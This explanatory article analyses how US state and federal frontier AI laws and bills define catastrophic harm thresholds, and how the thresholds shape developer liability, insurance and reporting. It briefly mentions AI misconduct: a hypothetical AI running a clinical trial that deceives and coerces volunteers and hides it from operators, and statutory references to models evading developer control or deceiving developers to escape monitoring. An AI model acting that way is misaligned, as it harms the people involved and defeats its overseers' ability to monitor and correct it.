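# Harm thresholds in frontier AI law: catastrophic misuse, developer liability and open-weight models

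## What a harm threshold is and which laws use one

Several American laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties, penalties or protection from lawsuits to a catastrophe that an AI model might help to cause, and they define that catastrophe with numbers. Most of the later ones are modeled on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute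 in an archive of AI legislation, has the full wording.

A harm threshold is the smallest harm, counted in deaths, injuries or money, that satisfies a definition of this sort. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would be large enough. Summaries tend to leave out the injuries. Even the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shortened the test to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

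SB 53 and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) use the term "catastrophic risk", which means the chance of a critical harm occurring. "Critical harm" is the term for the event itself in California's earlier bill SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill SB 3444.

### Models, weights and liability

These laws concern general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. SB 53 calls them "foundation models" and defines them as models that are trained on a broad data set, produce many kinds of output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's output fits the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (often abbreviated FLOP) that this takes. State laws use the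 term "frontier model" mainly for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A processor that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such processors running without a break would need about 116 days.

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, so the company can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller body of data, whether to teach it a specialty or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. If the resulting derivative model later figures in a catastrophe, a court or regulator has to decide how much responsibility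 the original developer bears. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown, which critics called infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to help disable a hospital network and patients die. Under a negligence rule, the families can win compensation only if they show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping tests of the model's hacking ability, and that this failure led to the deaths. Under strict liability, the developer must compensate them however careful it was. A liability shield blocks the families' suit if the developer has met certain conditions. A civil penalty, by contrast, is a fine that the state can collect for a broken rule even if nobody has been hurt.

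### Four uses of a damage figure

In SB 53, the threshold determines which risks a developer must assess. The law doesn't require an assessment of the risk that a model could help a fraudster steal $3 million, for example, even though that would be a serious harm. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. It must summarize its assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These duties apply before any harm occurs. Developers largely decide how to carry out the assessments because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed, the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose.

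A harm threshold can also help determine when a developer owes a penalty. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, banned the deployment of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. A developer that broke the ban faced a fine, so its liability depended partly on the scale of the harm its model might cause. The Future of Privacy Forum classifies this ban as "strict liability". That label seems wrong, because a rule that depends on whether a risk was unreasonable is closer to negligence.

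SB 53 connects the figure to fines less directly. If a catastrophic risk materializes, the developer has 15 days to report the resulting harm. It can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report, but not for the harm itself. Some incidents must be reported even if the harm is below the figure, such as when a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result.

Illinois's SB 3444 uses a harm threshold for nearly the opposite purpose, to define the harms for which a developer could avoid liability. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, published a transparency report, and not caused the harm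 intentionally or recklessly (by consciously disregarding a serious risk). The bill would therefore excuse such a developer's negligence, which is carelessness that falls short of recklessness. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, supported the bill (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026).

The shield covers only critical harms, which creates an odd cutoff. If a model materially enabled an attack that killed 99 people and did modest property damage, the victims' families could sue the developer under the ordinary rules. If the same attack killed one more person, the developer could invoke the shield.

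A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a harm threshold to limit what the government may do. Politico reported on the draft in October 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. The numbers match those in SB 53, but the consequence of meeting the threshold is far heavier, because the developer may have to withdraw a product rather than describe and manage a risk.

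Whether a high threshold is lenient or strict depends on what the law uses it for. If each drafter raised the casualty figure to 500, developers under SB 53 would have fewer scenarios to assess, and under Anthropic's draft the government would lose the power to stop some dangerous releases. Both changes favor developers. Under SB 3444, though, the higher figure would hurt them. A developer whose model had helped to kill 300 people would lose its protection from lawsuits and have to defend itself in court, unless the property damage reached $1 billion.

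### Coverage without harm

A separate rule, the scope test, decides which models or developers a law covers, usually based on compute, spending or revenue rather than damage. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A scope test and a harm threshold are easy to confuse because their dollar amounts can look alike. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the policy proposal behind its draft bill, has a scope test that a company can meet by spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, if it also trains large enough models. The draft bill's harm threshold is also $1 billion, but it refers to the cost of a disaster.

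A law can therefore cover a developer before any harm has occurred. SB 53 has required covered companies to publish frameworks and reports since January 2026. In November, the law firm Baker Botts wrote in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents AI labs had disclosed included no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. If SB 53 covered only developers whose models had already caused such harm, it would not have applied to any company.

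SB 53 also excludes models below its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, however dangerous they may be. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below the threshold although US government testing had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

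Some proposals use compute to decide which models must be tested, so no one has to estimate casualties first. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate every model above 10^26 operations before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

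A contribution test sets how much the model must have had to do with the harm. In SB 53, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, while SB 3444 concerns harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". Even if a disaster is large enough and the developer big enough, the definition does not apply if the model's part was trivial.

### The instruments and their dates

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to work out a different approach. The group published its final report in June 2025, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, incorporated its recommendations into SB 53. The new bill dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and most of its other contested parts, and relied on transparency instead. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Goodwin's *California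 Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and the Assembly committee's analysis both describe this sequence.

New York and Illinois followed, bringing the number of states with frontier AI laws to three by October 2026, by AEI's count in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A late amendment replaced much of New York's original wording with California's, including the 50-person figure, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds yearly independent audits (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). SB 3444 is a separate Illinois bill that has stayed in committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

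The European Union's AI Act is the main law that departs from the American pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the high casualty and dollar thresholds in US bills with the EU's broader approach, which also covers disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that no comprehensive federal AI law existed at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drawn most of the attention in the House. Its emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the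 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by late November Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, largely adopted the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
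|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Singer and Phillips-Robins |
| SB 53 | California | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Goodwin |
| RAISE Act | New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Wiley |
| SB 3444 | Illinois | Not law; last action on record is its return to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 | Illinois General Assembly |
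| SB 315 | Illinois | Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | National Law Review |
| AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024 | Text of the regulation |
| Great American AI Act | United States | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Before the House since 23 July 2026; outline of a rewrite published 19 November, full text still to come | Broadband Breakfast |
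| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | United States | Before both chambers since September 2026 | Crowell & Moring |
| Anthropic's draft bill | United States | Early private draft, as of 5 November 2026 | Baker Botts |

In September 2026 Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bill on AI safety. Cruz described it as addressing catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, but its text was not public. Crowell & Moring list two other federal bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would make the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) liable for hacking incidents.

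Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Federal bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

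## Why lawmakers tie duties to catastrophic damage

### The reasons legislators gave

In its analyses, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended both of Senator Wiener's bills as narrow. It wrote in *SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would bar the use of a model "only in extreme cases", where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. A year later it wrote that SB 53's high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations".

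The committee listed deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses among the harms that AI has already done, and said researchers were still debating whether malicious users or a loss of human control could cause widespread harm. SB 53 covers only the debated harms, partly because other laws already apply to many of the proven ones. The threshold marks where extra duties begin. SB 1047 stated that its duties added to those in other laws and took away no existing remedy, so the victim of a cloned-voice scam could still sue for fraud.

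Lawmakers also focus on catastrophic damage because it is hard to remedy afterward. A court can award compensation after a fraud, and a legislature can tighten the rules, but neither would do much good after an engineered pandemic. The committee quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that early rules might prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities jumped. Even when he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

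Newsom's working group added that lawmakers should focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The group's example was a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens but wouldn't guide them through making a new one. This reasoning supports SB 53's list of dangerous capabilities better than it supports the casualty threshold. An arsonist can kill more than 50 people without AI, so the size of a harm doesn't show that a model added to the risk.

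A harm threshold also lets lawmakers state what they want to prevent without tying the law to one generation of technology. In 2024, the committee doubted that 10^26 operations would stay the right line for long, because better training data and designs might make models below that line dangerous, while models above it might turn out to be harmless. It therefore proposed that a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, revise the compute figure from 2027 onward to keep the law applied to the models with the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. The definition of critical harm would have stayed the same, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment to its dollar figure.

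### Why a developer may take too little care

These reasons don't show why ordinary lawsuits would fail to make developers careful. The economic argument that they would fail starts from the fact that a developer collects a model's revenue but, unless the law intervenes, pays for none of the harm the model does to outsiders. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) calls this a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay for it.

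Lawsuits make developers pay for only some of the harm their models cause. Victims must trace the injury to a particular developer's model (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024) and, under a negligence rule, also prove that the developer was careless. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Judges sometimes limit damages after very large disasters because they consider enormous liability unfair, and courts can't collect more than a company has.

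Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to $100 billion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for $50 million a year is well worth buying. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it would refuse to spend $50 million a year to avoid it.

If the disaster has a yearly probability p and causes harm H, society's expected yearly loss is p × H. For a developer worth W, the expected yearly loss is p times the smaller of H and W. The two losses differ only when the harm exceeds the developer's worth. The table keeps the probability at 0.1% and assumes that victims' lawsuits always succeed.

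| Harm | Developer's worth | Society's expected loss per year | Developer's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $1 million | $20,000 |

At $1 billion in harm, the developer worth $10 billion could pay in full. It would buy any precaution that removed the risk for less than $1 million, which is also what society would want. It would still turn down the $50 million precaution, and rightly, because that is fifty times the expected harm. Deaths don't change this much, since awards of $10 million for each of 51 deaths would total $510 million. The startup worth $20 million, however, would refuse even a $500,000 precaution that would save society twice its cost.

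A developer's inability to pay for damage is a reason to worry about small developers and about disasters far above the statutory figures. It does not explain why SB 53 sets its line at $1 billion, since the law puts its heaviest duties on high-revenue developers, which are the most likely to be able to pay for a disaster of that size. A better defense of the figure is that nobody can predict the size of a disaster precisely. A developer that finds its model could help someone release a pathogen can't know whether 60 people would die or 6 million, and a fairly low line makes it assess the whole range.

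Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded that regulation should close the gap, with lawsuits as a supplement. They also noted that fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating its model's dangers, because its records could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. One of their remedies was to require the investigation by law, as SB 53's assessment duty partly does.

### Weil's proposal and the replies

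Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks lawsuits could do far more if courts or legislatures changed the rules. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, his article on the subject, starts from the problem in the first row of the table, that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. The article is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* and is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

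Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would also charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked. In his example, a system running a clinical trial for a risky drug struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

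The punitive award is 200 times the participants' actual losses, a large departure from current law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Weil acknowledges both obstacles and argues that state courts or legislatures could remove them. The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil answers that every safety regulation depends on a similar estimate, which regulators have to make before the system has failed in a revealing way.

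Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability, which the law already applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*). He argues that negligence pushes developers to adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability also gives them a reason to look for new ones. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would also make frontier developers strictly liable, let victims bring class actions, and void any contract that shifts a developer's liability onto someone else.

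The remaining part of Weil's plan is compulsory insurance, with a higher minimum for models with more dangerous capabilities. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argued that insurers would restrain reckless developers, because a company couldn't release a model that no insurer would cover. Insurance also increases the amount a court can collect. With a $1 billion policy, the startup in the last row of the table could pay its victims in full.

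The plan depends on warning incidents, and Weil accepts that it works badly if they are rare. Suppose only one in ten systems with that 0.2% risk ever produces a lawsuit. The developer would then expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion. To restore the full incentive, the court would have to award $20 billion, more than a company worth $10 billion can pay, so the original problem returns. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe any less likely. Someone replying under an online summary of the article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, suggested that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the risks of small failures and catastrophe are correlated.

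Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, one of the critics Weil was answering in 2024, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that strict liability is the wrong rule for the disasters that worry Weil. A developer that would go bankrupt either way gains little from making a disaster smaller. Under negligence, extra care might save the company by persuading a jury that it had acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can cut the chance to 1% by spending $10 million, to 0.5% by spending $50 million, or to 0.1% by spending $200 million.

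Under strict liability, the $10 million program is the cheapest for the developer. It leaves a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million, so its total expected cost is $60 million. With expected losses included, the $50 million program costs $75 million and the $200 million program costs $205 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer would choose the $50 million program if a jury would accept it as reasonable care, because the developer would then pay $50 million and owe no damages.

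Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million program, but by his own numbers that incentive is too weak. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million just to avoid liability. Neither rule gets a developer of this size to adopt the program, even though it is by far the best option for society because it cuts the expected damage from $4 billion to $200 million. This weakens his case for negligence somewhat, but it supports his broader conclusion that regulation before release is necessary.

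Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about failures that nobody could have predicted. Weil says a court can't find negligence if there was no reasonable precaution to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent, much as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems right that courts can find negligence on this basis, although few have yet ruled on harm from general-purpose models.

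Other critics worry about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that strict liability could discourage work whose public benefits outweigh its risks, because the developer would pay for the harm without collecting all of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidize those benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for harm. According to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, contends that state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. That is a reasonable concern about compulsory insurance to some extent, since small developers have the least money for premiums, though they are also the least able to pay for a disaster.

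Insurers might not sell the policies anyway. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that insurers usually cap their payouts and might find AI catastrophes impossible to insure, because nobody knows how likely or how large they would be.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act made operators buy insurance and in return limited what they would owe after an accident. Since 2024 the operator of a large plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

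A $100 billion accident would exceed this fund by about $84 billion. The Act makes it likely that victims of a moderately large accident will be paid, but it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Weil therefore opposes copying it for AI. He thinks it is more defensible for reactors, because regulators know what to require of a safe reactor, whereas nobody knows how to make highly capable AI systems safe. He was criticizing van der Merwe and colleagues, who had mentioned the Act only as an example of a legislature replacing judge-made liability rules.

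Price-Anderson caps the nuclear industry's payments at $16 billion, whereas the harm threshold in SB 53 does not cap what developers pay. Illinois's SB 3444 is closer to Price-Anderson, since both protect companies after a very large disaster. But reactor owners still pay the first $16 billion, while a developer that met SB 3444's conditions would owe the victims of a critical harm nothing. Those conditions do not include carrying insurance.

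### Objections to the figures

Any casualty threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since an attack with 51 victims is not different in kind from one with 50. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, and the committee called this high but gave no basis for the number.

The alternatives are no more precise. The version of SB 1047 that the committee analyzed in June 2024 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, so developers and courts would have had to guess it. Defining danger by what a model can do is also difficult. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that can find flaws in sophisticated software should count as abnormally dangerous if one that can attack critical infrastructure does, and whether a model that can find flaws only in simple software should count too.

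The threshold's arbitrariness matters little for a duty to assess risk, because no developer can tell in advance whether an attack would kill 49 people or 51. But under SB 3444, the number of victims can determine whether their families may sue, so the arbitrariness matters a great deal.

The casualty and damage thresholds apply separately, so they don't set a dollar value on a life, even though treating 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as enough might seem to imply $20 million per person, or $10 million under SB 3444's figures. An attack that killed 49 people and destroyed $900 million of property would be below both of SB 53's limits, although at $20 million a life the total would be almost $1.9 billion. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which would make little sense as a valuation. Ordinary liability still applies to deaths below the threshold, so a developer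 can't pay for permission to cause them. It is still fair to ask why a cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property and injures nobody should count as a catastrophe when one that kills 40 people does not.

A threshold could also lead regulators to ignore the warning incidents that Weil's proposal depends on. Legislators dealt with this by setting a separate standard for incident reports. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if it hurt nobody. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave them 15 days to report a theft of weights, or a model that, outside a test, deceived its developer to escape monitoring. The committee proposed shortening the deadline to 24 hours for an imminent threat, and having the attorney general publish an anonymized summary of the reports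 each year.

Deliberate misuse can still go unreported. If a user poisoned 30 people with a model's help, none of the reporting categories in that draft would apply, because the developer would not have lost control of the model, nobody would have stolen its weights, and the harm would be too small to count as catastrophic. Yet the case would be a clear warning that the model could help with a larger attack. A legislature could fix this without changing the threshold by requiring a report whenever a developer learns that its model gave expert-level help with a weapon that injured someone.

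## Defining the harm that counts

Under SB 53, a harm must be large enough to count as catastrophic and must come about in one of three ways. Either a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it commits a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight, or it evades the control of its developer or user. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the harm must be one "arising from a single incident" of this kind.

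Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet the size test and involve one of the three routes. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer on the law lists the size of the harm and the three routes as four bullet points joined by "or", which suggests that any one of them is enough. On that reading, a model that slipped out of its developer's control for an hour would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could not have hurt anyone. The statute excludes that case because it fails the size test.

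A very large harm can also fall outside the definition. Suppose a utility lets a model run part of a power grid, the model misjudges demand during a heat wave, and 60 people die in the blackout. The death toll is high enough, but the model attacked nothing, committed none of the four crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) and stayed under its operator's control. SB 53 does not require a developer to assess the risk of an accident like this.

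The table compares five definitions. The SB 1047 wording comes from the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and the first RAISE Act wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The amendment that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January copies SB 53's definition almost word for word, so the two share a column.

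| | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | First RAISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million, but not for the weapons route | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
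| Kind of loss | "Damage" | Damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible | "Damages to rights in money or property" | "Damages to rights in property" |
| Single incident required | No | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons route | Creation or use of a weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Creation or use of a weapon | Creation or use of a weapon |
| Cyberattack route | Conducting an attack on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions for one | An attack with no meaningful human oversight | No separate route | No separate route |
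| Criminal conduct by the model | With limited human oversight; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | With no meaningful human oversight; murder, assault, extortion or theft | With no meaningful human intervention; crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | With no meaningful human intervention; crimes of intent, recklessness or negligence |
| Further route | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Evading the control of the developer or user | None | None |
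| Leaves out lost share value | No | Yes | No | No |
| Leaves out lawful federal activity | No | Yes | No | No |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" twice. The second version, in the chapter that protects whistleblowers, refers to any "foundation model" rather than a "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company has no duty to assess that model.

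The row on criminal conduct changes the result for the blackout. A human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of a crime of gross negligence, which SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have counted. SB 3444 also counts crimes of ordinary negligence, and because it is a liability shield, this wider list gives developers more protection. None of the texts explains how to judge what a model intended, so a court would have to imagine a person doing the same thing and guess at that person's state of mind.

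### Counting people

SB 53's casualty threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in the July 2025 text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, and more than 50 in the September text. The committee's September analysis lists the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. The list doesn't include the lower threshold, presumably because it broadened the bill, and the analysis gives no reason for the change.

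Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough under SB 53. Coverage of Anthropic's draft federal bill has also dropped the injuries. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* refers to "50 deaths", while the article itself says killing or injuring more than 50 people. The article still omits that the injuries must be serious, which Baker Botts reported correctly. The headline makes the draft seem much harder to trigger than it is, because poison gas and many infections injure far more people than they kill.

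No text in the table defines a serious injury. A California court might borrow the state Penal Code's definition of "serious bodily injury", which includes loss of consciousness, concussion and broken bones. Someone who fainted from a gas and went home the same evening would then count. A court that required lasting damage would count far fewer serious injuries from the same attack. SB 1047 was even vaguer, because "casualties" normally includes the injured but the bill gave neither a number nor a minimum severity.

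### What counts toward a billion dollars

SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and defines property as tangible or intangible. That covers a wrecked transformer, and it should also cover erased customer records, ruined software or money taken from a bank account. Hospital bills and lost wages are not property damage in any ordinary sense. An engineered outbreak that closed schools and businesses for a month would cost far more than the law's $1 billion threshold, but most of that cost would not be property damage. The outbreak would have to qualify by the number of people it killed or seriously injured.

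Lost business is the hardest case. If ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until someone pays) stops a factory for a month, the machines are undamaged and the company may recover its data, but it has lost a month of sales. It isn't obvious that sales it never made were its property. The July draft of SB 53, like the first RAISE Act, referred to "rights in money or property", and a supplier's right to payment under a contract fits that phrase more easily. The final text dropped "rights in money" and added the definition that includes intangible property. It is unclear whether the legislature meant to exclude lost income, and the committee's list of narrowing changes does not include it.

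The statute does not count a loss in the value of equity, meaning ownership shares in a company. Without this exclusion, the money test would be very easy to meet. A company worth $500 billion loses $1 billion in market value when its shares fall by 0.2%, and an embarrassing but harmless breach could cause that. The exclusion covers a fall in value, so shares that a model stole would probably still count as lost property.

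Neither the first RAISE Act nor SB 3444 excludes falls in share prices from the damage that counts toward its threshold. Under SB 3444, a developer sued over a cyberattack that did $300 million of direct damage could therefore point to the fall in the victims' share prices, claim that the total loss exceeded $1 billion, and ask for the liability shield. A judge might well rule that a fall in share price does not damage anyone's rights in property, but the bill leaves the question open.

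### One incident or many

SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. Suppose two unconnected groups use the same model to make a poison, and each kills 30 people. The model has contributed to 60 deaths, but neither incident meets the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The developer would have to assess the risk only if it foresaw that one such attack could meet that threshold, which in practice it often would foresee.

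The rule has more effect on theft. If a model ran an automated fraud that took $5,000 from each of 300,000 people, the total would be $1.5 billion. The July draft would have covered this without much argument, because it referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text kept only "incident" and did not define it. A prosecutor could still argue that one continuous automated operation is one incident, but a defendant could cite the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" against that reading.

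Neither the first version of the RAISE Act nor SB 3444 requires the harm to come from a single incident, so harms from separate attacks can add up. This would have made the first RAISE Act stricter. The harm had to come from a developer's use, storage or release of a model, so if one release had enabled three attacks with 40 victims each, the total would have been 120.

Under SB 3444, adding the attacks together helps the developer. After the first of those three attacks, the families of the 40 victims could sue under the ordinary rules. Once the third attack brought the total to 120 deaths, the developer could argue that all the deaths formed one critical harm and that the shield now covered the first families' claims too. The drafters probably did not intend a developer's protection to grow as its model enabled more attacks, and a single-incident rule would prevent this.

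SB 1047 had no general rule of this kind, but it expressly counted the damage from a "series of cyberattacks". That fits how criminals work, since a gang that finds one flaw in a widely used program normally exploits it against many victims over several weeks.

### Cyberattacks that a person directs

SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful "oversight, intervention, or supervision" by a person. This condition comes before the words "either a cyberattack" in the statute, so it applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the statute the same way.

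This leaves a large gap for cyberattacks that a person supervises. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write malware, tests it, picks a hospital network, launches the attack and adjusts the code when the hospital's defenses block it. If 60 patients die, the harm is large enough, but the attack probably doesn't count because a person supervised it throughout. A biological attack with the same division of labor would count, because the weapons route requires only expert-level help from the model.

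SB 1047 would probably have covered the hospital attack. Its cyberattack provision included a model "providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack, but only on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. That would probably have included a hospital network but not a furniture maker. SB 53 dropped the limit on targets and added the limit on human involvement, so each definition covers attacks that the other misses.

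The drafting history suggests that the legislature knowingly narrowed the route. In July 2025, the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and its condition about human intervention applied only to other crimes. By September, the legislature had removed the word "assist" and extended the condition to cyberattacks. Courts usually treat such a deletion as evidence that the legislature meant to exclude what the deleted word covered.

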